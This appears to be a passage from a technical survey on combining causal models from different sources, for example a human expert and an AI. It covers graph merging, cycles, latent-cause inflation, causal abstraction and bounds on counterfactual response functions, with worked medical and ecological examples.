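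The two experts' models in their famine example do not merge. The experts agree that rainfall affects crop yield and that crop yield affects famine. Expert 1 thinks that political conflict affects famine only by reducing the yield. Expert 2 thinks that conflict affects famine directly and has no effect on the yield.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct causes of crop yield | rainfall, conflict | rainfall |
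| Direct causes of famine | crop yield | crop yield, conflict |

Both graphs contain the same four variables, so there are none to leave out, and the direct causes of both yield and famine differ between the graphs. The first condition therefore fails in both directions. The experts disagree about facts. If we could hold the yield fixed and end the conflict, expert 1 would expect no change in famine, while expert 2 would expect a change for at least one level of yield.

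A third expert adds that government corruption causes political conflict but otherwise agrees with expert 2, and their two models can be merged. To choose a policy, Alrajeh and colleagues assign probabilities to the groups of experts who could all be right together. If a policymaker initially trusts experts 1, 2 and 3 with independent probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, then expert 1's model gets a probability of 0.14. The remaining 0.86 goes to models in which conflict affects famine directly.

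When two models merge, the merged model has no loops and keeps every causal path between variables from the same original model. Any statement about the effects of intervening on one expert's variables is true in the merged model exactly when it is true in her own model. The merged model also covers interventions that neither expert could consider alone, such as changing both the arrest policy and the formal sanctions. In our terms, the merged model is a common refinement that matches interventions.

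The second condition is strict. Suppose the doctor's model has infection → pain, the AI's has infection → inflammation → pain, and inflammation also depends on a random term that the doctor's model lacks. This term affects pain without passing through anything the doctor counts as a direct cause, so the condition fails, even though leaving inflammation out of the AI's graph gives exactly the doctor's graph. Alrajeh and colleagues therefore also define a weaker relation, which requires the models to agree only when the outside variables they don't share have some default value.

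They weaken the conditions further for cases where each expert knows of different causes. In an example about radicalisation in prisons, one expert attributes the state of order in a prison to corruption, lax management and prisoners' freedom of movement. The other attributes it to rapid growth in the number of prisoners, prisoners helping to keep order, and deprivation. A merged graph would give order six direct causes. But neither expert knows what happens when causes from both lists are unusual at once, so the merged model leaves those cases undefined.

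Bradley, Dietrich and List showed that no rule for merging causal graphs satisfies a list of seemingly reasonable requirements. Alrajeh and colleagues avoid this result partly by refusing to merge some models and partly by rejecting a neutrality requirement. When two experts cover the same variables, Alrajeh and colleagues use a non-neutral rule that includes an arrow only if both experts drew it.

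How hard it is to check the conditions depends on how the experts write their equations. If each equation is a table listing every combination of values, checking takes time polynomial in the size of the tables, which grow exponentially with the number of variables. If the equations are short formulas, the problem is co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as checking that a logical formula is true for every assignment of values. It can be solved in polynomial time with a batch of queries to a solver for NP problems.

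### Experts with different focus areas

A missing arrow can mean that an expert looked for an effect and found none, or that she never looked. Friedenberg and Halpern (2018), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, distinguish the two cases by giving each variable a focus set, which lists everything the expert considered as a possible cause of that variable.

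In their framework, model 1 can explain model 2 with respect to C if three conditions hold. First, C has the same possible values in both models. Second, model 1's focus set for C contains model 2's. Third, whenever setting the variables in model 2's focus set gives C some value in model 2, there is a context in which the same setting gives C that value in model 1. The idea is that expert 2 may have worked in circumstances that she didn't notice but that expert 1's model includes.

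Their example is a chemical reaction with two reactants, A and B. Expert 1 studies the reaction and knows that it requires a combined amount of A and B of at least 9 if the temperature is freezing, 5 if it is cool and 4 if it is hot. Expert 2 studies how B forms and knows that freezing adds 2 units of it. She never considered temperature as a cause of the reaction, and believes that the threshold is always 5. Expert 1's model can explain this belief, since expert 2 may always have observed the reaction at cool temperatures. Expert 2's model can likewise explain expert 1's belief that temperature doesn't affect B. The merged model takes the reaction from expert 1 and the production of B from expert 2, so temperature affects both. The two models would be incompatible under the conditions of Alrajeh and colleagues.

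The merged model contradicts some of expert 2's predictions, so it is not a refinement of her model in the strict sense. Suppose it is freezing, there are 2 units of A, and there would be 1 unit of B without the effect of temperature. Expert 2's model then has 2 + 3 = 5 units and predicts a reaction, whereas the merged model requires 9 units and predicts none. The merged model is closer to Armstrong's kind of refinement, in which a new model may correct an old one.

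Explanations of this kind can be too easy to find. Suppose one model computes C as the sum of three variables, and another sets C equal to a single variable D that the first expert never considered. The second model can explain every observation, but only if D happens to have the right value each time. Friedenberg and Halpern count the contexts an explanation needs and suggest giving less weight to merged models that need many. The count is 1 in their simple example and 30 in one like this.

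Sometimes a model can explain each variable separately but not all of them together. Suppose that in one model C is 1 exactly when A and B differ. In the other, a common cause makes A and B equal, yet C takes both values. If we combine the equations, A and B are always equal, so C can never be 1. Friedenberg and Halpern treat such models as incompatible and say that the experts need more experiments.

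Checking whether one model can explain another is complete for the complexity class Π₂ᴾ, which researchers believe is harder than co-NP. It is harder because, for every setting in one model, we have to search for a suitable context in the other. Friedenberg and Halpern expect the check to be feasible in practice because models in the natural and social sciences often have few variables.

### Loops and time steps

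Suppose that in the doctor's graph, pain (A) causes poor sleep (B), which increases inflammation (C), while in the AI's graph, inflammation causes pain. Merging the two graphs creates the loop A → B → C → A.

Adding variables can't remove the cycle between pain and inflammation. Every arrow in a smaller graph stands for a path in the larger graph it came from, so a joint graph would need a path from pain to inflammation and another back. An acyclic graph can't contain both.

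A loop can also appear when no two arrows are opposed. In an example from Friedenberg and Halpern, one expert's model has A → B and C → D, and the other's has B → C and D → A. Neither expert considered the causes that the other found, so Friedenberg and Halpern's method keeps all four arrows, which form a loop. Their test is to put all the arrows of both models into one graph and look for loops, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. If this graph has no loop, neither does the merged model. The merged model may still be acyclic when the graph has a loop, because merging sometimes drops arrows.

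Opposite arrows in the two graphs may also describe different cases. Alrajeh and colleagues mention Halpern's definition, which allows A to be an ancestor of B in one context and B to be an ancestor of A in another, as long as no context contains a loop. For example, pain might increase inflammation in some patients, while inflammation might cause pain in others. Their own merging method does not use this definition.

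Another possibility is to split each variable into time steps. The doctor's "pain → inflammation" then means that today's pain affects tomorrow's inflammation, and the AI's "inflammation → pain" means that today's inflammation affects tomorrow's pain. All the arrows point forward in time, so they can't form a loop, and both graphs come from the same larger one. They seemed to conflict because the doctor and the AI used the same words for variables at different times.

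But "set pain to zero" no longer describes a single intervention. Take an artificial case in which tomorrow's inflammation is present exactly when there is pain today, and tomorrow's pain is present exactly when there is inflammation today. A patient has both today. We can relieve the pain today, tomorrow or on both days:

| When we relieve the pain | Pain tomorrow | Inflammation tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
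| Never | yes | yes |
| Today only | yes | no |
| Tomorrow only | no | yes |
| Both days | no | no |

Anyone using the doctor's causal claim must therefore say which day it is about. This is harder if the original variable was an average, such as mean pain over a week. The same average can result from mild pain every day or from two very bad days, and these patterns may affect inflammation differently.

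Time-splitting can reconcile almost any pair of opposite arrows, so removing a conflict this way is weak evidence that both sources are right. Dated records in which each effect follows its cause would make the evidence stronger.

### Hidden causes and the inflation argument

A graph can rule out a joint distribution even when that distribution matches every piece. Suppose the doctor's judgement X, the marker Y and the AI's state Z have no arrows between them and are related only through three independent hidden causes. U affects X and Y, V affects Y and Z, and W affects X and Z. Each of X, Y and Z may also have its own random term.

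X, Y and Z can't be three fair coins that always agree, even though each pair of variables has a common cause. Wolfe, Spekkens and Fritz show this in *The Inflation Technique for Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, using a method they call inflation. They work out what the same equations would produce if the hidden causes were connected to the variables differently.

We replace W with two independent copies, and let one affect X and the other affect Z. X and Y still share U, and their inputs have the same distribution as before, so they must still always agree. Y and Z still share V, so they always agree too, which means that X and Z always agree. But X and Z no longer have a common cause, so they are independent fair coins and agree only half the time. This contradiction shows that the original graph can't produce the distribution.

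The argument turns a causal question into a marginal problem. After the change, the pieces over {X,Y} and {Y,Z} are the ones we started with, and X and Z are independent in the piece over {X,Z}. If the graph is right, these three pieces must have a joint distribution, so they must satisfy the earlier inequality, P(X ≠ Z) ≤ P(X ≠ Y) + P(Y ≠ Z). If all three variables are fair coins, the left side is now 1/2. In our earlier triangle, X = Y and Y = Z each had probability 0.9, and a joint distribution existed when X = Z had probability 0.8. The right side is then 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which is less than 1/2, so the graph with three separate hidden causes cannot produce that joint distribution either.

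For other graphs, one can test the graph by making several copies of every hidden cause and observed variable. A group of copies whose causes are connected in the same way as in the original graph must have the original distribution, and groups with no causes in common must be independent. If these distributions are incompatible, the graph is wrong. The graph may still be wrong if they are compatible, because a larger set of copies could reveal a conflict.

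The distributions that a graph allows may not form a convex set, as Budroni and colleagues point out, whereas the compatible families in the linear programme do. For example, our three-cause graph allows the distribution in which X, Y and Z are always 0 and the one in which they are always 1, but not an equal mixture of the two.

A single hidden cause that affects all three variables can make them always agree. Yet the projection rules turn that graph into the same three two-headed arrows as the graph with a separate hidden cause for each pair. *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (Evans, 2014) shows that ordinary graphs with two-headed arrows can't represent every case that arises from leaving variables out. It replaces them with hypergraphs called mDAGs, in which one edge can connect any number of variables that share a hidden cause. mDAGs also remain correct under interventions on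 the observed variables.

When we merge graphs from sources that each cover two variables, we should therefore ask whether the hidden causes they report are separate or the same. A graph with one hidden cause behind all the variables and no other arrows avoids the conflict, but it allows every joint distribution and so has no testable content. *Margins of discrete Bayesian networks* (2015) makes this point about models of evolutionary trees, where a single edge would connect all the observed variables, and calls the result "rather uninteresting" for statistical inference.

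### Overlaps at different levels of detail

So far, the models have used the same variables wherever they overlap. Schooltink and Zennaro consider detailed models that describe the overlap differently. A causal embedding maps the relevant variables of a detailed model to some of the variables of a coarser one, and also maps their values. Several detailed variables may map to the same coarse variable.

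The two graphs must agree on directed paths and common causes, counting only paths that pass through no variables in the mapping between their endpoints. The coarse graph must have a directed path from X′ to Y′ exactly when the detailed graph has one from some variable corresponding to X′ to some variable corresponding to Y′. Likewise, X′ and Y′ must have a common cause, observed or hidden, exactly when some pair of their corresponding detailed variables does. A direct arrow in one graph can therefore correspond to a chain in the other, and a hidden common cause in one can correspond to an observed variable in the other.

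Their example combines two models of a forest. One covers human hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes. The other covers wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. The coarse model has variables for humans, predators, deer and squirrels. The embedding adds red and fallow deer together to get deer, and wolves and eagles to get predators.

Schooltink and Zennaro tested this on simulated data, with 2,000 samples for one model and 4,000 for the other. They estimated the joint distribution of deer and squirrels and measured the error as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect estimate. The error was 0.34 with the smaller dataset, 0.77 with the larger one, and 0.22 with the two merged. They attribute the improvement to the larger number of samples. But sample size can't be the whole explanation, because the larger dataset gave a worse estimate than the smaller one even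 though both sampled the same simulated forest.

The merged dataset also gives an estimate for predators and humans together, which neither original dataset records. The method has to fill in the missing values, here from the two most similar records, so the estimate depends on how we fill them in as well as on the data.

The coarse model is not a common refinement. It is no more detailed than the models it joins, since we can't recover the number of red deer from the total number of deer. Its maps run from the two original models to the joint one, and a common refinement needs maps in the opposite direction. The model that generated the simulated data comes closer to a common refinement. It keeps wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer, squirrels, humans and berries as seven separate variables, and we can recover the variables of either original model by leaving some out and adding others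 together.

As with time steps, the effect of an intervention in the coarse model depends on which detailed intervention produces it. In the equations behind the simulation, every two extra fallow deer reduce the number of squirrels by one, while red deer have no effect on squirrels. Removing 100 fallow deer therefore adds 50 squirrels, and removing 100 red deer adds none, although both reduce the total number of deer by 100. The coarse model can't predict both results from that total alone. This can happen even when the graphical conditions are satisfied, so Schooltink and Zennaro define a separate measure of how far the predictions differ.

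### Starting from data

If the sources can supply their data, we can start from the data instead of their graphs. Schooltink and Zennaro describe a 2011 algorithm by Tillman and Spirtes that takes datasets with overlapping variables and returns a class of causal graphs that fit them. Bang and Didelez extended this work in 2025 to cases where we already know something about the order of the variables.

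The algorithms return many graphs because different graphs can imply the same independences. As Budroni and colleagues explain, the chain X → Y → Z and the common cause X ← Y → Z both make X and Z independent given Y, so we can't tell them apart from observations. In X → Y ← Z, by contrast, X and Z are independent until we condition on Y.

Knowing the order in which variables occur can rule out many candidate graphs. Suppose there are no hidden causes, X and Z are dependent but become independent given Y, and we know that X comes before Y. Then X → Y → Z is the only possible graph. But to establish the conditional independence, we need records that contain all three variables. If one dataset covers X and Y and the other covers Y and Z, we can't rule out a direct arrow between X and Z, so more graphs are possible.

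## Matching the effects of interventions and counterfactual claims

Two people can draw the same causal graph and still disagree about how strong an effect is or which patients it occurs in. Merging their graphs is therefore not enough to build a joint model that matches the effects of interventions or counterfactual claims.

### Intervening and coarsening in either order

Take a detailed model and a coarse one, with a coarsening map f from the worlds of the first to the worlds of the second. Each model comes with a list of the interventions it covers, including "do nothing". A second map, ω, sends each detailed intervention i to the coarse intervention ω(i) that describes it. The detailed model is a causal refinement of the coarse one if every coarse intervention describes at least one detailed intervention and if, for every detailed intervention i and every coarse world n,

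P_coarse(n | do(ω(i))) = Σ P_detailed(w | do(i)) over all w with f(w) = n.

On the right side, we intervene in the detailed model and then coarsen the result. On the left side, we coarsen the intervention and then carry it out in the coarse model. Both must give the same distribution. If i is "do nothing", the equation is the ordinary condition for a refinement. A joint model matches interventions if it is a causal refinement of both the human's model and the AI's, with a separate pair of maps for each.

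This definition follows *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), which calls the coarse model an exact transformation of the detailed one. The paper also requires ω to preserve order. In a room with two light bulbs, for example, we can remove one bulb and then the other, so the coarse description of removing both must include everything fixed by the coarse description of removing one. Exact transformations compose, so an exact transformation of the coarse model is also an exact transformation of the detailed one.

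*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example with 99 voters and two advertisements. The voters form three groups of 33, and the members of each group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The coarse model keeps only the number of votes in favour from each group and the winner. If the only interventions are to run or drop an advertisement, the two routes agree. But if we could also force voter 3 to vote in favour, no intervention in the coarse model would match this. The other 32 votes in the group would still vary, and so would the group's total, whereas an intervention on the total would set it to a fixed number.

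The same test works for prediction over time. In an example from *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, a forum post about how people and AI systems represent the world, someone draws coloured balls from an urn and tracks only the number of blue balls times the number of red ones. If the product is 4, there may be four blue balls and one red, or two of each. Another blue ball brings the product to 5 in the first case and to 6 in the second. The product alone therefore can't predict its next value as well as the full record of draws can.

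### Total cholesterol

Rubenstein and colleagues give a medical example of a causal refinement that fails. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and ran experiments with diets that changed it. Some found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. According to the consensus that Rubenstein and colleagues cite, LDL is harmful and HDL is protective, so two diets can raise the total equally but have opposite effects on heart disease.

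The same problem arose with the total number of deer in the forest example. Setting a total does not specify the mix of its parts, and the coarse model has only one intervention for mixes that have different effects.

*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) discusses this problem for any treatment that is a total of several components, and notes that Spirtes and Scheines called such effects "ambiguous" in 2004. To give do(total = t) a definite meaning, we need a distribution π over the mixes of components that add up to t:

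P(disease | do(total = t)) = Σ P(disease | do(LDL = l, HDL = t − l)) · π(l | t), summed over l.

The distribution π describes how the intervention is carried out. We can't copy it from the mix of LDL and HDL in untreated patients, because a diet may change one without changing the other. Two experiments with different diets have different π's, so their results can differ and both be right.

Intervening on the total is unambiguous if its components all have the same influence on the outcome. In another example from Rubenstein and colleagues, which Beckers and Halpern restate, each of m effects is a weighted sum of n causes plus noise. If every cause has the same total weight a across the effects, then the average effect is a·n/m times the average cause, plus noise, regardless of which causes we change to shift their average. LDL and HDL fail this condition because their weights have opposite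 signs.

The same ambiguity arises between a human and an AI when one human word covers several of the AI's variables. Suppose the AI distinguishes pain from fear, but a doctor speaks only of distress. Then "relieving distress improves sleep" may be true if the doctor gives painkillers but false if the doctor reassures the patient. We can make the claim precise by naming the treatment, specifying π, or replacing "distress" with the AI's two variables.

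### Stricter definitions

An exact transformation can link models that differ in their counterfactual claims. In the two earlier models of a treatment X and recovery Z, the equations for Z were Z := M and Z := X ⊕ M, where M is a fair coin. No experiment on X can distinguish these models, so each is an exact transformation of the other when f and ω are identity maps. But the treatment changes individual outcomes only in the second model.

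This agreement depends on the coin being fair. If M is 1 with probability 0.9, the treatment lowers the probability of recovery from 0.9 to 0.1 in the second model, and the first model can't reproduce that with any coin. Beckers and Halpern object to exact transformations partly because a convenient distribution can hide such a difference. They define a uniform transformation, which has to pass the test for every distribution of the detailed model's random terms, as *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) explains.

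Beckers and Halpern also object that Rubenstein and colleagues choose ω separately from f, so a suitable ω can mask differences between interventions. In their own definition of an abstraction, f determines ω. An abstraction is strong if the coarse model covers all the interventions that make sense for it, not just a selected list. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats this as the plain ("vanilla") case. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful version. In it, f sorts the detailed variables into separate groups and computes each coarse variable from one group. A joint model can meet this condition for both a human and an AI even when the human's groups cut across the AI's, because the human and the AI each have their own map.

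The looser definition allows some odd results. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) constructs an exact transformation in which the coarse model lacks a causal relationship it should have. It also shows that rearranging equally probable values of f sometimes leaves the transformation exact, even if the new arrangement makes no causal sense.

*Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* warns of a similar problem in translating an AI's states into human terms. If we require only that the AI's translated predictions agree with those of the human's model, a translation can pass by describing an imaginary world that the human's model predicts easily. This agreement is necessary, but we also need evidence that the translation describes the actual patient.

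### One set of pieces for each intervention

For each intervention that both models cover, the distributions they predict after it need a joint distribution that respects the correspondence, just as the observed distributions do.

Let T be 1 if a patient takes a certain painkiller, D be 1 if the patient has a bleeding ulcer, and E be 1 if the patient has an ulcer of any kind. By definition, every D is an E. One patient in ten takes the painkiller. The other figures are also invented:

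| | Human's probability of D | AI's probability of E |
|---|---|---|
| Among patients with T = 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Among patients with T = 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| After do(T=1) | 0.9 | 0.185 |

The human believes that the painkiller causes bleeding ulcers and that nothing else links the two, so if everyone took it, the proportion with ulcers would be 0.9, as it is now among those who take it. In the AI's model, the painkiller has no effect on ulcers, and the two are correlated because ulcers cause pain and patients in pain take painkillers. Giving the drug to everyone would therefore leave the proportion with ulcers at its current 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.185.

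The observations are compatible, since D is less common than E both with and without the painkiller. Because every D is an E, they even have only one joint distribution:

| | Bleeding ulcer | Other ulcer | No ulcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| T = 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.81 |

After do(T=1), Strassen's condition requires the probability of D to be at most that of E. But D has probability 0.9 and E has probability 0.185, so no joint model satisfies both causal claims and the definition.

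The pieces for different interventions also constrain each other. Patients who would take the painkiller anyway are unaffected when we make everyone take it. So for all values d and e,

P(D=d, E=e | do(T=1)) ≥ P(T=1, D=d, E=e).

Suppose the human drops the figure of 0.9 for do(T=1) but keeps the observed figures, and the AI's claims are unchanged. Those who already take the painkiller contribute 0.09 to the probability of a bleeding ulcer after do(T=1). The others can contribute at most 0.185 − 0.095 = 0.09, because no more of them would have an ulcer, bleeding or not. That probability must therefore lie between 0.09 and 0.18. This would fit a painkiller that causes no ulcers but makes existing ones bleed.

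The conflict disappears if "every D is an E" is only a regularity in the records. Let D now mean blood in the stomach, from whatever source, and suppose that so far every patient with D has also had an ulcer. To build a joint model, let U be 1 with probability 0.1, and let V be an independent random number between 0 and 1. The equations are:

- T := U.
- D is 1 if V is below 0.9 when T = 1, or below 0.05 when T = 0.
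- E is 1 if V is below 0.95 when U = 1, or below 0.1 when U = 0.

Without intervention, T equals U, so D never occurs without E and all the observed probabilities are correct. The intervention do(T=1) changes T but not U. D then has probability 0.9 and E has probability 0.185, matching the two sources. However, D now occurs without E in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of patients, those with U = 0 and V between 0.1 and 0.9.

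We should therefore note which pairs the correspondence excludes by definition and which are only absent from the records. We can't tell from paired records alone whether a regularity would hold under an intervention. Someone could remove many conflicts by claiming that it wouldn't, but here that claim can be tested. If it is true, most patients in a trial of the painkiller should have bleeding without ulcers.

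In some families of models, observations and effects never conflict. *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* works with linear models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of earlier variables plus noise, and the noise terms may be correlated. Suppose that a unit increase in A raises B by α and C by γ, and that a unit increase in B raises C by β. The path through B accounts for αβ of the effect on C, so we give the direct arrow from A to C the weight γ − αβ. Correlated noise can then account for any observed covariances, so any effects fit any covariance matrix once the order of the variables is fixed. The ulcer example is more restrictive because D and E are yes-or-no variables linked by a definition.

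### Response functions

Causal claims can also narrow the choice of joint model. In *Merging joint distributions via causal model classes with low VC dimension*, Janzing (2018) asked informally when distributions that come with causal models have a unique joint distribution and joint causal model, which he called the causal marginal problem. Suppose that X causes Y, that Y causes Z, and that neither pair has a common cause. X can't also have a direct arrow to Z, because it would then be a common cause of Y and Z. A hidden common cause of X and Z is ruled out for the same reason, since it would affect Y through X. So the graph is the chain X → Y → Z, and the only joint distribution is P(X,Y) · P(Z | Y).

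Janzing points out that this argument needs a claim about the graph, not just matching probabilities. For special parameter values, an experiment on Y can give the same probabilities for Z as the records do, even with an extra arrow from X to Z.

Gresele and colleagues turned the problem into one about counterfactuals. In their main example, X is a treatment, Z is recovery, and Y is another cause of recovery, such as a genotype. One dataset covers X and Z, another covers Y and Z, and no dataset covers all three. X and Y are independent, and there are no hidden common causes.

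With a single yes-or-no cause, Z can depend on X in only four ways, called response functions:

| Response function | Z without treatment | Z with treatment | Patient | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 0 | 0 | never recovers | a₀ |
| Z = 1 | 1 | 1 | always recovers | a₁ |
| Z = X | 0 | 1 | treatment helps | a₂ |
| Z = 1 − X | 1 | 0 | treatment harms | a₃ |

The random term in the equation for Z only selects one of these functions, so the four probabilities determine everything the model implies about how Z responds to X, including counterfactuals.

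Let p₀ be the probability that an untreated patient fails to recover, and p₁ the same for a treated patient. Untreated patients fail to recover if they never recover or if treatment would have helped them, so a₀ + a₂ = p₀. In the same way, a₀ + a₃ = p₁. All four probabilities sum to 1, which leaves one free number, λ = a₀:

a₁ = 1 − p₀ − p₁ + λ, a₂ = p₀ − λ, a₃ = p₁ − λ.

None of these can be negative, so λ must lie between max(0, p₀ + p₁ − 1) and min(p₀, p₁). A randomised trial doesn't narrow this range because, without hidden causes, it gives the same p₀ and p₁ as the records. Gresele and colleagues call a₂ + a₃ the counterfactual influence of X on Z. This is the probability that a patient's outcome would have differed with the other treatment. It equals p₀ + p₁ − 2λ, so it decreases as λ increases.

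### The sixteen joint functions

With two yes-or-no causes there are four combinations of inputs, and Z can be 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 joint functions. Each of them consists of one function of X for patients with Y = 0 and another for patients with Y = 1. We can therefore arrange them in a square:

| | Y = 1: Z = 0 | Y = 1: Z = 1 | Y = 1: Z = X | Y = 1: Z = 1 − X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
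| **Y = 0: Z = 0** | always 0 | Y | X and Y | Y and not X |
| **Y = 0: Z = 1** | not Y | always 1 | X or not Y | not both |
| **Y = 0: Z = X** | X and not Y | X or Y | X | X differs from Y |
| **Y = 0: Z = 1 − X** | neither | Y or not X | X equals Y | not X |

A joint model gives a probability to each of the sixteen cells. Anyone who doesn't record Y sees a mixture of the rows and columns. For each of the four response functions of X,

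a_j = P(Y=0) · (total of row j) + P(Y=1) · (total of column j).

The model of Y and Z gives four more equations of the same kind, with X and Y exchanged. All eight are linear in the sixteen probabilities and the free parameters of the two smaller models, so a linear programme can find a joint model or show that there is none. It can also find the largest and smallest possible values of λ, or of a counterfactual probability such as Alice's chances without the treatment. Eight equations rarely determine sixteen probabilities, so there are usually many joint models.

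### Ruling out the "exclusive or" model

Suppose that X and Z are independent, half of all patients recover, and nobody with Y = 0 recovers. Then θ, the probability that Y = 1, must be at least 0.5, since everyone who recovers has Y = 1.

The model of Y and Z is fully determined. Z can't be 1 when Y = 0, which excludes the functions Z = 1 and Z = 1 − Y. The function Z = Y must have probability 1/(2θ) to make half of all patients recover, and the remaining probability goes to Z = 0.

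The model of X and Z is not determined. With p₀ = p₁ = 0.5, the four probabilities are λ, λ, 0.5 − λ and 0.5 − λ, where λ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The model Z := M has λ = 0.5. The "exclusive or" (XOR) model, Z := X ⊕ M, has λ = 0, so treatment in this model helps half the patients and harms the other half.

Now we combine the two. Patients with Y = 0 don't recover with or without treatment, so only the first row of the square can have positive probability. That row's total is 1, and the equation for a₀ becomes

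λ = (1 − θ) + θ · P(always 0).

The last term can't be negative, so λ is at least 1 − θ. The other three equations give "Y" a probability of λ/θ, and give "X and Y" and "Y and not X" a probability of (0.5 − λ)/θ each. These values are possible for every λ from 1 − θ to 0.5.

| θ | Possible λ from X and Z alone | Possible λ after adding Y and Z | Largest possible influence of X |
|---|---|---|---|
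| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.8 |

The XOR model needs λ = 0, which is impossible whenever some patients have Y = 0. So if a doctor holds the XOR model of the treatment and an AI holds the model of Y, they have no joint model that matches counterfactuals. They do have a joint model that matches observations and interventions, such as one in which Z depends only on Y and a random term.

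The statistician Philip Dawid has criticised counterfactual models as "metaphysical", partly because they can have implications that no data could refute. Gresele and colleagues reply that data on further variables can refute such models even when more data on the original variables can't. Their argument still relies on causal assumptions that the two datasets don't establish. For example, if no patient with Y = 0 had ever taken the treatment, we couldn't learn from the records how those patients respond to it. The independence of X and Y rules this out, and we could check that independence by recording X and Y together, even without Z.

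### What a second cause can't rule out

Gresele and colleagues also give an example in which the conclusion matters to patients. In it, 50% of patients have long-lasting symptoms without a medication, and 40% do with it. These figures allow λ to be anything from 0 to 0.4. If λ is 0, the medication helps 50% of patients and harms 40%, while the other 10% recover quickly either way, so a patient might well refuse it.

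A second study finds that 40% of people have a certain genotype and that all of them have long-lasting symptoms. So at least 40% of patients never recover quickly, whatever they take. Since only 40% of treated patients have long-lasting symptoms, λ must be exactly 0.4. The medication therefore harms nobody and helps 10% of patients. Another 50% recover quickly with or without it, and the remaining 40% don't recover quickly either way.

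The exact answer depends on the genotype's frequency being equal to the reported rate of long-lasting symptoms among treated patients, which is 40%. If the genotype's frequency were 41%, at least 41% of treated patients would have long-lasting symptoms, and no joint model would fit the reported rate.

The second study could show that the drug was harmless, but no study of this kind could have shown that it harmed anyone. Gresele and colleagues prove that, with two independent yes-or-no causes and no hidden ones, if any joint model exists, one exists in which both λ's have their largest possible values. At its largest value, λ equals p₀ or p₁, so a₂ or a₃ is 0. So if a treatment helps on average and a joint model exists, there is a joint model in which the treatment harms nobody.

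To see why, let q(x,y) be the probability of not recovering under each combination of causes, and label the values of X and Y so that 1 is the worse value of each on average. Gresele and colleagues prove that we can choose these four probabilities so that changing either cause from 0 to 1 never lowers q. We then assign each patient a random number V between 0 and 1, and the patient fails to recover if V is below q(x,y). Changing X or Y from 0 to 1 can then prevent a recovery but never cause one, so each has only the counterfactual influence that its average effect requires.

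Following Karl Popper, Gresele and colleagues suggest that a model with strong counterfactual influence gains support if it remains consistent with successive new datasets, because any of them could have contradicted it. But the model with the least influence passes all the same tests, so they can't show that the model with stronger influence is right.

To find out how often a second cause narrows the range, they simulated two settings with 1,000 random draws each. In the first, the probability of Z = 1 for each combination of X and Y was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the second, it was more often close to 0 or 1. They compared the pairs of λ's that the two datasets allow separately with those that remain when the models have to fit together. In both settings the range shrank in at least 30% of the draws, sometimes by more than half, and the reductions were larger in the second setting.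 These frequencies depend on how the simulation draws its probabilities, so we can't use them to estimate how often real datasets would narrow the range.

In the simulation, excluding a value of λ also differed from excluding a pair of values. A value for X may be possible with some values for Y and impossible with others. So if we don't know either model exactly, we may have to reject a pair without being able to reject either value in it. Knowing one model exactly narrows the range for the other.

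### More causes, hidden causes and experiments

With m yes-or-no causes, there are 2ᵐ combinations of inputs and therefore 2^(2ᵐ) joint functions, which is 256 for three causes, 65,536 for four and more than four billion for five. Gresele and colleagues suggest allowing only simple functions. With two causes, for example, we might require Z to be 1 exactly when a weighted sum of X and Y exceeds some threshold. This removes "X differs from Y" and "X equals Y" and keeps the other fourteen functions. The restriction is a further assumption about the world, and it would be wrong if Z really depended on X and Y in either of the two removed ways.

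The extra difficulty comes from never observing an effect together with all of its direct causes. In the chain Y → Z → X, each variable has at most one direct cause, so if there are no hidden causes, the two datasets contain as much information about the joint model as a single dataset over all three variables.

Hidden common causes leave more probabilities free. If something unobserved affects both the treatment and recovery, patients who take the treatment may respond to it differently from those who don't. We then need eight probabilities, one for each combination of a value of X and a response function. The records leave four of these free, and an experiment on X fixes at most two of those four. The joint model has 64 probabilities, one for each combination of X, Y and a joint function. The problem is still a linear programme. For a patient whose X, Y and Z we know, the joint model gives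 the probability of recovery if both causes had been set to other values. But we may want to know what would have happened if only the treatment had changed, and the model doesn't determine this because we don't know whether the treatment affects Y.

Experiments on single causes are common, but experiments on combinations of causes quickly become expensive. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (Garrido Mejia, Kirschbaum et al., 2024) shows how to estimate the effect of a combination from observational data and experiments on single causes. For example, an agronomist might have one experiment on nitrogen fertiliser and another on potassium, and want to know how both together affect the yield. The method allows hidden common causes among the potential causes, but none between a potential cause and the effect. It expresses each experimental result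 in terms of the unknown probabilities of the effect given all the causes. From the probabilities that fit the data, it then selects those with the greatest conditional entropy, which leave the effect as uncertain as possible once the causes are known.

They also use the method to find out which candidate variables are direct causes. On synthetic data it did better than the best earlier method for merging datasets and about as well as a standard independence test that needs joint observations of all the variables.

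For two yes-or-no causes, the distribution of the causes and the effect's probabilities given each cause separately don't always determine the effect's probability when both causes are set, contrary to one of their theoretical claims. Their proof counts four equations for four unknowns, but the equations aren't independent, because each cause's pair of equations implies the same overall probability of the effect. Suppose the causes are two independent fair coins. If the effect occurs exactly when they differ, it has probability 1/2 given either value of either cause. The same is true if the effect is a third independent fair coin. The data are identical, but setting both causes makes the effect certain or impossible in the first case and leaves its probability at 1/2 in the second. The maximum-entropy method would choose 1/2 in both cases.

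## Choosing among many joint models

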